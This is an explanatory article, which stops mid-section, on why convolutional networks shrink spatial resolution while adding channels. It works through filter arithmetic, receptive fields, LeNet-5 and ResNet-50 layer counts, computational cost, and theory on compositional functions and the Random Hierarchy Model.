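# Why deep networks build hierarchies of features: how convolutional networks trade spatial resolution for feature depth

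## What a convolutional network does to an image

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to analyse images, for instance to name the object in a photograph or read a handwritten address. It is a series of layers, each of which computes a grid of numbers from the grid before it. Training determines what each layer computes by adjusting the network's internal numbers on many examples to improve its answers.

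In most convolutional networks, the image enters as a large grid with a few values at each point. As it passes through the network, the grid gets smaller and the list of values at each point gets longer, so a photograph with tens of thousands of points ends up as a few dozen points with hundreds or thousands of values each. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, say convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, first developed for language processing, have largely replaced them since, and their designers must also choose whether to shrink the grid.

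### One filter, worked by hand

A digital image is a grid of positions, each holding one or more values called samples. A greyscale image has one sample per position, which records brightness. A colour image has three, for red, green and blue, so it consists of three grids of the same size, called channels. The number of grid positions is the image's spatial resolution.

The example image is greyscale, six pixels wide and six high, and shows a bright vertical bar (1) on a dark background (0). A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image. The filter below responds to vertical edges.

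```
image           filter       responses       after ReLU    after pooling
0 0 1 1 0 0     -1 0 1       3  3 -3 -3      3 3 0 0       3 0
0 0 1 1 0 0     -1 0 1       3  3 -3 -3      3 3 0 0       3 0
0 0 1 1 0 0     -1 0 1       3  3 -3 -3      3 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0                  3  3 -3 -3      3 3 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the sample under it, and add up the nine products. Every row of that corner reads 0, 0, 1, so every row contributes 1 and the total is 3. One step to the right the total is 3 again, and the next two steps give −3 and −3. In symbols, the response at row i and column j is

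y(i, j) = b + Σ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n),

where x is the image, w the filter, b a constant (the bias, zero here), and the sum runs over the filter's nine cells. The output is 4×4 because a filter of width K fits into W − K + 1 places along an input of width W. Designers who want to keep the full size put a border of zeros around the input, which is padding.

The same nine weights produced all sixteen responses. A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, would need 36 × 16 = 576 weights. Convolutional layers share weights because an edge detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, and a network without shared weights would have to learn it again at every location.

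The network then applies a nonlinearity to each response separately. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. According to *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, consecutive convolutions with no nonlinearity between them collapse into a single linear map, so stacking them would gain nothing.

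In the example, ReLU keeps the positive responses, which marked the left side of the bar, where dark gives way to bright, and removes the negative ones, which marked the right side. A second filter with the signs reversed (1, 0, −1 in each row) recovers the right side, giving rows of 0, 0, 3, 3 after ReLU. The pattern a filter responds to is a feature, and the grid of its responses over the whole image is a channel, or feature map. This layer has two channels, while the first layer of a modern network may have 64. When the input has several channels, a filter has a separate set of weights for each and adds up the results. For example, a filter with weight +1 on red and −1 on green can detect a border between a red and a green region of equal brightness, which would be invisible in greyscale.

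The last step, pooling, replaces each small neighbourhood of responses with one number. Here it takes the largest value in each 2×2 block, which leaves the first channel with rows of 3, 0 and the second with rows of 0, 3. Pooling is a form of downsampling, which means reducing spatial resolution. The other common way to downsample is to increase the stride, the step by which a filter moves. For an input of width W, a filter of width F, padding P and stride S, the output width is (W − F + 2P)/S + 1. Without padding, a 3×3 filter on a 7×7 input gives a 5×5 output at stride 1 and a 3×3 output at stride 2.

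### Shifts, and what a second layer adds

When the bar moves one sample to the left, the first filter's raw responses change from 3, 3, −3, −3 to 3, −3, −3, 0. The pattern shifts one step with the bar, a property called equivariance. Invariance means that the response stays the same when the input changes in a given way. *Computer Vision (Part 2)* (University of Pennsylvania, 2025) ties the two properties to different tasks. A classifier's label should be invariant because a cat is still a cat wherever it sits in the picture, but a system that has to find the cat needs an answer that moves with it.

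Pooling converts only some equivariance into invariance. If the bar moves one step left from its original position, the first channel still pools to 3, 0, but if the bar moves one step right, the channel pools to 3, 3.

A second layer can pick out the bright bar with a 2×2 filter that spans both pooled channels, with weight 1 on the left column of the first channel and on the right column of the second, and 0 elsewhere. The filter's response to the bar is 12. Its response is 6 to a single edge, dark on the left and bright all the way to the right, and 0 to a dark bar on a bright background, so with a bias of −6 and a ReLU the unit responds only to the bright bar. The filter also gives 12 for all three positions of the bar, even though the pooled values differ. How far this tolerance to position carries over to large trained networks is an empirical question.

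The second-layer unit depends on the whole 6×6 image, whereas each first-layer response depends on only a 3×3 patch. The region of the input that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Receptive fields grow with every layer, and downsampling speeds up the growth, as Dive into Deep Learning notes. Without the pooling step, the same 2×2 filter would have covered only a 4×4 patch.

"Depth" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them makes much of the literature hard to follow. Li and colleagues use it for the third dimension of a block of values, which counts channels, while "deep learning" gets its name from the number of layers. Here, feature depth means the number of channels a layer has at each position, and network depth means the number of layers. The toy network has a feature depth of 2 after its first layer and a network depth of 2, counting only layers with weights.

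A layer's representation of an input is all the values the layer computes for that input. The pooled layer represents 36 samples with eight numbers. Engineers often remove the last layer of a trained network and reuse the representation beneath it for another purpose, called a downstream task. For example, a network trained to classify photographs might be reused to classify medical scans. How well this works depends heavily on what information the representation has kept. The number 12 is enough to establish that the image contains a bright bar, but not which of the three positions the bar is in.

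### From the cat's cortex to LeNet

The design comes from physiology. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single brain cells in forty anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They used "receptive field" to mean the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where stimulation can influence a cell's firing. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington had first used the term for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex.

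Hubel and Wiesel classified 233 of their 303 cells as simple. A simple cell had side-by-side regions where light either excited or inhibited it, much like the positive and negative columns of the edge filter. Both the position and the orientation of a stimulus were critical, and rotating it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply. The other 70 cells were complex. They were just as sensitive to orientation but much less sensitive to position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region about 16 degrees long.

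To explain the difference, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell takes its input from a set of simple cells that respond to the same orientation at slightly different positions, so that an edge anywhere in the region excites at least one of them. They called the scheme tentative and had no direct evidence of the wiring. They also suggested that it might help an animal recognise a form wherever it falls on the retina without wasting thousands of cells on each form, one per position.

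*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) turned the proposal into a working model and extended it to higher stages. The neocognitron was a simulated network of three modules, each with a layer of S-cells (for "simple") followed by a layer of C-cells (for "complex"). S-cells detected features, and all the S-cells in one plane had the same input weights at different positions. Each C-cell received input from a patch of S-cells in one plane and responded strongly if at least one of them did. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, match the S-cells to a convolution with a ReLU and the C-cells to something like average pooling.

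The neocognitron learned without labels, by strengthening the inputs of whichever S-cells responded most. After each of the digits 0 to 4 had been presented twenty times at random positions, each digit activated its own single C-cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared. Each module added a little tolerance to shifts. The grid shrank from 16×16 at the input to one position at the end, but every layer had 24 planes. The network also worked with all ten digits, but only with careful tuning. Fukushima attributed this to having too few planes, but his computer did not have enough memory to try more.

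By the end of the decade a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was training a similar architecture with backpropagation, which computes how much each weight contributes to the error so that training can adjust it. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that read zip codes from real mail, with an error rate of 3.4% on the test set. In this network the number of feature maps did rise, from 4 to 12, while the grid shrank from 24×24 to 4×4. The researchers explained that higher-level features need less precise coding of their location, and that the loss of precision is "actually advantageous" because a slight shift or distortion of the input then has less effect.

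### The argument of 1998

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) gave the fullest early statement of the trade in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. The paper introduced LeNet-5, a network that reduced a 32×32 image to 120 feature maps of a single position each. LeCun and colleagues argued that once a network has detected a feature, its exact location becomes less important, and only its approximate position relative to other features is relevant. In their example, an image shows a seven if it contains the endpoint of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the endpoint of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The precise coordinates of these features don't help identify the digit, and they are "potentially harmful" because they will differ from one person's seven to the next.

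To remedy this, LeCun and colleagues proposed making the feature map coarser. After each of its first two convolutional layers, LeNet-5 has a subsampling layer that averages 2×2 blocks of responses, which halves the height and width of the grid. Alternating the two kinds of layer produces a "bipyramid", their term for a structure in which the number of feature maps rises as the resolution falls. They claimed that a network can achieve a large degree of invariance to geometric transformations if it progressively reduces the resolution and adds feature maps to compensate for the loss.

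The toy network shows why resolution has to fall progressively. If each of its two channels is pooled to a single number straight after the first layer, the bright bar and the dark bar both give 3 and 3, because only the relative position of the two edges distinguishes them. With gentler pooling, the second layer can still detect which edge is on which side and record this as the strength of a "bright bar" channel. The network can then discard the positions of the edges.

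The example of the seven makes the argument plausible, but it is not a measurement. The argument also combines three questions that could have different answers.

LeCun and colleagues reduce resolution to make the network tolerate changes in position, because a feature's precise position varies for reasons unrelated to which character the image shows. A coarser grid also takes less computation, since the arithmetic in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of output positions. A designer with a limited computer would therefore want to shrink the grid even if exact positions did no harm.

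A network can reduce resolution without adding channels, as the neocognitron did. Saying that extra feature maps "compensate" for lost resolution suggests that they hold something the lost positions used to hold, but doesn't specify how many channels would replace each position. Another possible reason for adding channels is that edges can combine into far more patterns than there are kinds of edge, so later layers need more channels whether or not resolution falls. Fukushima's difficulty with ten digits is consistent with either explanation.

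A network could in principle compare an image with large templates in a single step, but convolutional networks detect edges first and whole shapes later. LeCun and colleagues argue that extracting local features before combining them into larger ones helps because neighbouring samples in an image are highly correlated, and small neighbourhoods fall into a limited number of categories, such as edges and corners. If they are right, the argument holds whether or not the grid shrinks, so it also applies to a network that stacks many layers at full size.

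## How each stage gives up positions and gains features

LeNet-5 is small enough that one can count every value it computes. LeCun and colleagues labelled its convolutional layers C and its subsampling layers S, and numbered them in order.

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Grid × channels | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | | 32×32×1 | 1,024 |
| C1 | 5 | 1 | 28×28×6 | 4,704 |
| S2 | 2 | 2 | 14×14×6 | 1,176 |
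| C3 | 5 | 1 | 10×10×16 | 1,600 |
| S4 | 2 | 2 | 5×5×16 | 400 |
| C5 | 5 | 1 | 1×1×120 | 120 |

The total number of values more than quadruples at the first convolution, because six filters each produce a map almost as large as the image. Subsampling cuts the total to a quarter, the second convolution raises it a little, and it only falls after that. The increase at the first convolution adds no information about the image, since all 4,704 values in C1 depend on the same 1,024 pixels. Each position now has six numbers, one for each of six local patterns, instead of a single brightness.

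ResNet-50, a much larger network, has a similar profile. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as one of a family of residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark. Its layers fall into stages, which are groups of consecutive layers with the same spatial resolution.

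| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid × channels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224×224×3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112×112×64 | 802,816 |
| Max pooling | 56×56×64 | 200,704 |
| End of 56×56 stage | 56×56×256 | 802,816 |
| End of 28×28 stage | 28×28×512 | 401,408 |
| End of 14×14 stage | 14×14×1,024 | 200,704 |
| End of 7×7 stage | 7×7×2,048 | 100,352 |
| Global average pooling | 1×1×2,048 | 2,048 |

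From the 56×56 stage onwards, each stage has a quarter as many positions as the one before and twice as many channels, so the total number of values halves. Keeping every value would take four times as many channels, or eight times as many for a three-dimensional scan. *TRIUNE-Net* (2026) folds each block of positions in such a scan into extra channels.

By the end of its last stage, ResNet-50 has turned three colour samples at each of 50,176 positions into 2,048 feature values at each of 49. This is mostly an exchange of one kind of number for another, since the output still has two thirds as many values as the photograph. The large reduction comes next, when global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions.

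### How much of the image one value depends on

If only 49 positions are left, each has to stand for a large part of the photograph. The receptive field gives an upper limit on how large. For layer l, with filter width k_l and stride s_l,

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)), with r_0 = 1.

A unit in layer l takes input from k_l neighbouring units in the layer below. One of those already covers r_(l−1) pixels. Each of the others adds as many pixels as separate two neighbours in that layer, and that spacing is the product of all the earlier strides. For LeNet-5 the sums are:

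```
C1:    1 + (5 − 1) × 1  =   5
S2:    5 + (2 − 1) × 1  =   6
C3:    6 + (5 − 1) × 2  =  14
S4:   14 + (2 − 1) × 2  =  16
C5:   16 + (5 − 1) × 4  =  32
```

Every unit in C5 therefore depends on the whole 32×32 image. Without the two subsampling layers, the three convolutions would cover only 13×13 pixels, and covering the whole image would take eight layers of 5×5 filters.

Designers use the formula to choose filter sizes. For example, *IDSD* (2026) applies it to a network that separates signals of 1,024 samples, to find combinations of filter width, pooling width and number of blocks that give a receptive field close to 513.

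Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a closed form of the recursion and used it to compute the receptive fields of well-known networks. VGG-16, an earlier and simpler design, has a receptive field of 212 pixels, while ResNet-50 has one of 483, more than twice the width of its input. Across the networks they compared, accuracy on ImageNet rose roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field. They cautioned that the networks with larger receptive fields also differed in their number of layers, their channels and much else, so the trend can't show that larger receptive fields caused the improvement.

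The figure of 483 also overstates how much of the image matters to a unit, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the unit along many more paths than pixels at its edge. For example, three one-dimensional layers with filters of width 3 and every weight equal to 1 have a receptive field seven samples wide. From left to right, the samples have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output, so the middle three account for 19 of the 27 paths.

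Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in many cases this profile approaches a bell curve as layers are added. They measured a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and called the region where that influence is more than negligible the "effective receptive field". In a stack of n equal layers with stride 1, the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n, but the bell curve widens only in proportion to √n.

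With filters of width 3 and equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve after n layers is √(2n/3). Fifteen layers have a theoretical field of 31 samples, but nearly all the influence comes from an effective field of about 13 samples at the center (two standard deviations to each side). With sixty layers, the theoretical field grows to 121 samples, but the effective field only doubles, to about 25.

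Luo and colleagues then measured real networks, including a residual network that labelled street scenes pixel by pixel and halved the resolution four times. Its theoretical field was 505×505 pixels. Training widened its effective field from about 100 pixels across to nearly 150, still far short of the theoretical size. In a separate test, they replaced three layers in a stack of fifteen with stride-2 convolutions, and the effective field grew considerably.

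A more recent measurement is also consistent with downsampling causing most of the widening. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports the width of the bell curve at the end of each ResNet-50 stage, averaged over 5,000 photographs. The width grew by an average factor of 2.29 per stage, close to the stride of 2 between stages.

A small effective field can be enough for some tasks. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026), networks that traced blood vessels in microscope and retinal images used a smaller share of their theoretical field as their filters got larger. Spreading the filter weights further apart widened the field but did not improve the results, which suggests that the original field was already wide enough for vessels.

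### What the extra channels cost

A convolution with k×k filters computes C_out numbers at each of H×W output positions, and each number takes k² × C_in multiplications. The cost of the layer is therefore about

H × W × k² × C_in × C_out.

Halving the grid's height and width divides the number of multiplications in a convolutional layer by four. Doubling the input and output channels multiplies it by four, so the two changes cancel. For instance, a 3×3 layer with 128 input and 128 output channels takes 115.6 million multiplications on a 28×28 grid, and so does one with 256 of each on a 14×14 grid. Doubling the channels without shrinking the grid would take 462 million. The first layer of a new stage takes half as many multiplications as the layers after it, because it still receives the old number of channels.

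He and colleagues built this into their design rules. Layers with the same grid size have the same number of filters, and the number of filters doubles when the grid size halves, "so as to preserve the time complexity per layer". The 3×3 layers in ResNet-50 follow these rules, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in successive stages. Layers of 1×1 filters then expand each of these fourfold, giving the 256 to 2,048 channels in the table.

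The rule keeps only the amount of arithmetic constant. In the example above, the number of stored values halves, while the number of weights quadruples from 147,456 to 589,824. In LeNet-5, similarly, layer C1 has only 156 trainable parameters but applies them at 784 positions, which makes 122,304 connections. Layer C5 has 48,120 parameters, four fifths of the network's total, and uses each one once.

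Ten years later, designers still give limiting computation as a reason to reduce resolution. *A Large Convolutional Neural Network for Clinical Target and Multi-organ Segmentation* (2025) runs its later blocks at reduced resolution for computational efficiency. In *REViT-v2*, which describes a transformer that handles rotated and reflected images consistently, Zaheer, Moon and Park (2026) write that falling resolution lets later stages have more channels "without exceeding the cost".

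Shrinking the grid reduces computation even more for attention, the operation in transformers that compares every position with every other. A 56×56 grid needs 9.8 million comparisons, while a 7×7 grid needs 2,401. In *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba*, Ramachandran, Parikh and colleagues (2026) therefore use full attention only in the last of their four stages, where they call the computation it requires negligible.

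Convolutions with the same operation count can take different amounts of time to run. *Beyond MACs* (2026) tested seven pairs of convolutions with matching operation counts. In each pair, one had higher resolution and the other had more channels. The one with more channels was faster on most of the hardware, which gives designers another reason to put their layers late in the network.

A coarser grid reduces the computation per channel, which lets a designer add channels. This doesn't explain why adding channels is the best use of the freed computation, since a designer could instead add layers or make the network faster. In *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, He and Sun (2014) tested some of the alternatives by changing one part of a network at a time while holding its total computation nearly fixed.

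He and Sun added a pooling step late in an eleven-layer network, which shrank the grid from 18×18 to 6×6. Each filter on the new grid took a ninth as much computation, so one layer could have 2,304 filters instead of 256. The share of ImageNet pictures that the network misclassified fell from 33.8% to 32.9%. They credited the extra filters, but pointed out that filters on a coarser grid also take in a wider region, and their test can't separate the two effects. The error also fell, from 37.4% to 35.5%, when they replaced three layers of 256 filters with six layers that had fewer filters each and took the same total computation.

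Exact doubling looks more like a convenient default than an optimum. The largest network in Munir, Zhang and Marculescu (2025), *VCMamba*, goes from 64 channels to 128 and then to 320. *Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026) compares 462 networks whose channel counts came from a search using language models. The most accurate tenth had more of their capacity in low-resolution stages than the least accurate tenth, which supports the general pattern of adding channels as resolution falls. But the best network had 64 channels in its first layer, then 192, then 724, and only 256 in its last five layers.

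### Why later layers need more channels

To put numbers on LeCun and colleagues' example of the seven, suppose a first layer has one channel each for the horizontal stroke end, the corner and the vertical stroke end. Each channel is an 8×8 grid with a 1 where its feature occurs and 0 elsewhere, so the layer has 192 values. Max pooling over 4×4 blocks reduces each channel to a 2×2 grid, which shows only which quarter of the image contains the feature.

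```
                   horizontal end    corner    vertical end
a seven                 1 0           0 1          0 0
                        0 0           0 0          1 0

its mirror image        0 1           1 0          0 0
                        0 0           0 0          0 1
```

A second-layer filter can now detect the seven. It has weight 1 on the upper left cell of the first channel, on the upper right cell of the second, and on both lower cells of the third. With a bias of −2 and a ReLU, the unit outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for the seven. In the mirror image, only the vertical end matches the filter, so the sum is 1 − 2 = −1 and the ReLU outputs 0. A shape with one of the three features missing also gives 0.

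The only positional information the second layer needs here is the quarter in which each feature lies. The horizontal end may be at any of 16 positions in its quarter, the corner at any of 16 in its quarter, and the vertical end at any of 32 in the lower half, so 8,192 placements produce the same output. A layer without pooling would need some other way to treat all of these placements alike.

The scheme is crude. Some of the 8,192 placements would not look much like a seven, and a narrow seven written too far to the right would score 0 because all its upper features would fall in one quarter. LeNet-5 avoids such a sudden drop in score because its pooling is gentler.

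The second layer turns a spatial arrangement of three features into one number in one channel. Any other arrangement that matters needs another filter, and the arrangements soon outnumber the features. Three features that can each fall in any of four quarters have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements, not counting repeated or missing features. The claim that extra feature maps "compensate" for lost resolution seems best read as meaning that they encode the relations between positions that the coarser grid can no longer express, so the positions themselves can be discarded.

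In LeNet-5, 15 of the 16 maps in layer C3 take input from only some of the six maps in layer S2. Six of the C3 maps combine three neighbouring maps each, nine combine four, and one combines all six. LeCun and colleagues did this partly to limit the number of connections, but mainly to force the maps to learn different features by giving them different inputs. Even this small layer uses only 15 of the 35 possible groups of three or four maps.

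The counting argument makes growth in channels plausible but doesn't establish how much growth is right. Most arrangements never occur in images or make no difference to the answer, and several channels together can represent a pattern, so each pattern doesn't need its own channel. *Evaluation of Convolutional Neural Network For Image Classification* (2026) gives the usual justification, that deeper layers encode more abstract patterns and benefit from more capacity. Its network doubles its channels twice, then holds them constant in the last stage to avoid extra parameters, so in practice the number of channels also depends on the parameter budget. Growth isn't strictly necessary, since standard vision transformers keep the same grid and the same number of channels throughout.

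### What the nonlinearity adds

Combining features in this way depends on the nonlinearity between convolutions, without which they collapse into a single linear map. To see the collapse, take a one-dimensional signal x and a filter that subtracts each sample from the next:

y_i = x_(i+1) − x_i.

Applying the same filter to y gives

z_i = y_(i+1) − y_i = x_(i+2) − 2x_(i+1) + x_i,

which is what one filter with weights 1, −2, 1 computes directly. Any two filters of widths k and m merge in the same way into one of width k + m − 1. Luo and colleagues relied on this when they analysed a stack of linear layers as one kernel convolved with itself many times.

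Extra channels don't prevent the collapse. The filters along each path from an input channel to an output channel merge into one, and adding up the paths through all the intermediate channels still gives a single filter. Strides and average pooling are weighted sums too, so they also merge. If LeNet-5 lost its nonlinearities, each of the 84 units in the fully connected layer after C5 would compute a weighted sum of the 1,024 input samples. The network up to that layer would be 84 fixed templates, and the number of layers wouldn't affect what it could compute.

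Pooling helps a network detect a feature wherever it appears, which a fixed template does badly. In the worked example with the bright bar, the edge filter gave 3, 3, −3, −3 along each row. These responses average to 0, the same as for a blank image, because the bar's left edge cancels its right edge. Applying a ReLU before averaging changes the row to 3, 3, 0, 0, which averages to 1.5. The pooled value then shows that a left edge occurred somewhere in the row.

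LeNet-5 used a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU, and applied it in the subsampling layers too. Each subsampling unit multiplies the average of its four inputs by a trainable coefficient, adds a trainable bias and passes the result through the S-shaped function. If the coefficient is small, the unit stays on the nearly straight part of the curve and only blurs its input. If the coefficient is large, the unit acts roughly like an AND or an OR of its inputs, depending on the bias. An OR unit is active when a feature occurs at any of the four positions, which is close to what Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for complex cells.

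## Why layered features need fewer parameters and fewer examples

LeCun and colleagues argued for building shapes up from edges, but they did not measure how much this saves over comparing the image with large templates in one step. Theorists have since calculated the savings in both weights and training examples. The savings can be very large, but only if the task has a layered structure. They come mainly from depth, so they give weaker support for shrinking the grid and weaker still for adding channels.

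### A function shaped like a tree

Suppose a task assigns one number to every list of eight inputs, and the calculation can proceed in pairs:

```
f(x1, ..., x8) = h7( h5( h1(x1, x2), h2(x3, x4) ),
                     h6( h3(x5, x6), h4(x7, x8) ) )
```

Each of the seven functions h1 to h7 takes only two numbers. The first four turn the eight inputs into four values, h5 and h6 turn those into two, and h7 combines those two into the answer, so a diagram of the calculation is a binary tree. In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) call functions built this way hierarchically local, because every step combines only a few values and the steps build on one another.

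They compared two networks that approximate f. The shallow one has a single hidden layer, and every unit in it takes all eight inputs. The deep one has the same structure as the tree, with a small group of units for each of the seven functions, and each group takes only two numbers. A shallow network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so the comparison depends on how many units it needs.

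Let d be the number of inputs and ε the largest error allowed anywhere. If f never changes faster than its inputs do, the number of parameters needed is of the order of

- ε^(−d) for the shallow network, and
- d × ε^(−2) for the deep network that matches the tree.

With eight inputs and an allowed error of 0.1, the shallow network needs about 100 million parameters. The deep one needs about 700, or 100 for each of its seven functions. Halving the allowed error multiplies the shallow network's count by 256 and the deep network's by 4. LeNet-5 has 1,024 inputs, for which the shallow formula gives 10^1024 parameters at the same error of 0.1. Theorists call this exponential growth with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality.

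The exponents come from the number of inputs each part of the network takes. If a function changes no faster than its inputs, its values at grid points about ε apart are enough to approximate it to within about ε. The grid has on the order of 1/ε points along each axis, so a function of eight inputs needs about (1/ε)^8 points, while a function of two needs only about (1/ε)².

The other half of the proof deals with errors that pass from one small network to the next. Write g1, g2 and g5 for the small networks that stand in for h1, h2 and h5, each accurate to within ε. Then

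|h5(h1, h2) − g5(g1, g2)| ≤ |h5(h1, h2) − h5(g1, g2)| + |h5(g1, g2) − g5(g1, g2)|.

The last term is at most ε, because g5 is within ε of h5 everywhere. The term before it is the error carried up from the first level, which is at most 2ε if h5 changes by no more than the total change in its inputs. The second level is therefore off by at most 3ε, and the same reasoning gives 7ε at the top. The theorem has to bound the largest error rather than the average because g5 must be accurate at whatever values g1 and g2 produce.

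The formula d × ε^(−2) ignores constant factors, so it leaves out this accumulation. To keep the final error within 0.1 in the worst case, each small network would need an error of 0.1/7, which raises the number of parameters from 700 to about 34,000. For 1,024 inputs, the same calculation gives about 10^11 parameters, still far fewer than 10^1024.

Smooth functions also need fewer parameters. If f has m bounded derivatives, the exponents shrink to d/m and 2/m, so even a shallow network can approximate a very smooth function of eight inputs with few parameters. But an image has thousands of inputs, and few image tasks are likely to involve functions with thousands of bounded derivatives.

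### What the theorem leaves open

The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all functions of d inputs that change at a limited rate, and many tree-shaped functions are far easier to approximate. For example, the sum of eight inputs has a tree form, but a single unit can compute it. Poggio and colleagues therefore cite particular functions for which the gap between deep and shallow networks is certain, including a family of classification problems, due to Telgarsky, that a deep network solves without error while a shallow one needs exponentially many units.

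The theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. Whether training finds them, and from how many examples, is a separate matter.

The theorem does not require weight sharing either, since the seven functions may all differ. Poggio and colleagues credit the advantage of convolutional networks to their local connections, and tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained two networks with four convolutional layers each, using 3×3 filters, a stride of 2, and 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels. One shared its filters across positions, and the other learned separate filters for each position. Both clearly beat fully connected networks with two and five layers. Since the five-layer network also did worse, the result favours local connections over depth alone as the explanation. But both local networks halved their resolution at every layer, so the test cannot separate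 the effect of local connections from that of a shrinking grid.

Each level of the tree has half as many values as the one below, which suggests why a grid might shrink. The tree doesn't explain why feature depth would grow, because in the theorem every node passes on a single number, however many units compute it, which amounts to one channel at every level.

To address whether real tasks have this structure, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider a much wider class of functions. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each take at most a small fixed number of inputs, and if the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than some power of d. They prove that this class includes every efficiently computable function, meaning one that a computer can calculate in time that grows no faster than a power of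 d. To prove this, they rewrite the calculation as a circuit of logic gates, which can serve as the simpler functions because each gate has only a few inputs.

Recognising a cat is presumably computable in this sense, so a deep, sparsely connected network of moderate size can do it. But this class of functions is too wide to explain much about images. It also includes recognising cats after a fixed scrambling of all the pixels, where local filters would be useless, and it includes encryption functions. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich and others which implies that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can learn every function in such a class from examples. Since cat recognition and encryption are both compositionally sparse but only cat recognition is learnable in practice, the explanation must lie in a narrower property. For images, two candidates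 are that the simpler functions combine neighbouring positions and that ordinary training examples give evidence of what those functions are.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Parameter count is a doubtful measure of how hard a function is to learn, because modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), Huang, Rosasco and colleagues instead measure the overall size of a network's weights by multiplying together one norm per layer. They show that for compositionally sparse functions, which are built from simpler functions of a few inputs each, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to each simpler function, but not with the number of inputs to the whole function. The result holds for networks of any width above a threshold.

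In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) invented an artificial task with a known hierarchy, the Random Hierarchy Model, and trained networks on it to see how many examples the networks needed. They wanted to understand how networks can learn from so few real photographs. By one estimate, ImageNet pictures vary in about 50 independent ways. Covering every combination of just two values for each would take 2^50 examples, about 10^15, but the dataset has only about 10 million.

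The model generates each example starting from its label. A rule replaces the class with a group of s high-level features, further rules replace each of these with a group of s lower-level features, and so on through L levels, so the finished input has d = s^L features. Every class, and every feature above the lowest level, has m alternative rules, and the features at each level come from a vocabulary of size v. Cagnetta and colleagues draw the rules at random once and keep them fixed, so generating an example from a label only involves choosing one of the m rules at each replacement.

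A small case has two classes, two levels, groups of two and three rules each:

```
class A -> PQ, PR, RP        P -> xy, xz, zx
class B -> QQ, QP, RR        Q -> yy, yx, zz
                             R -> xx, yz, zy
```

One might generate an example of class A by choosing PQ, then xz for P and yy for Q, which gives the input xzyy. The pairs xy, xz and zx are synonyms because they all stand for P, so replacing xz with zx gives zxyy, which still belongs to class A. No pair stands for more than one feature, so the input always determines the class. In a photograph, the class might be a portrait, its features a face and a background, and the face's features eyes and a mouth.

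Each of the (d − 1)/(s − 1) forks uses one of m rules, so with n_c classes there are n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible examples. The small case has 2 × 3³ = 54. A more realistic case has s = 2, L = 3 and v = m = n_c = 8. Its inputs are eight features long and its tree has seven forks, like the function f above, so there are 8 × 8^7 = 16,777,216 possible examples. But each of the three levels has only 64 pairs, so a table with 192 entries is enough to determine the class of every input.

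Whether a network finds the equivalent of that table depends on how many layers it has. Cagnetta and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on hierarchies with s = L = 2 and increasingly large vocabularies. The number of examples needed to reduce the error to 70% of that of random guessing grew in proportion to the number of possible examples.

Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers did far better. They brought the error below a tenth of the guessing level with about

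n_c × m^L

examples, regardless of the vocabulary size. In the larger case this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one example in every 4,096. If the law for shallow networks carries over from the four inputs at which Cagnetta and colleagues measured it to eight, then a shallow network would need some fixed share of 16,777,216, and even a share of 1% comes to about 168,000. As the input gets longer, the requirement for deep networks grows only as a power of d (here d³ for each class), while the total number of examples grows exponentially.

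### Grouping the synonyms

An efficient way to solve the task is to learn which pairs are synonyms and replace each pair with a symbol for the feature it represents. Eight input features become four symbols, then two, then the class. Each round of replacements halves the number of positions and discards only which synonym occurred, which doesn't affect the class.

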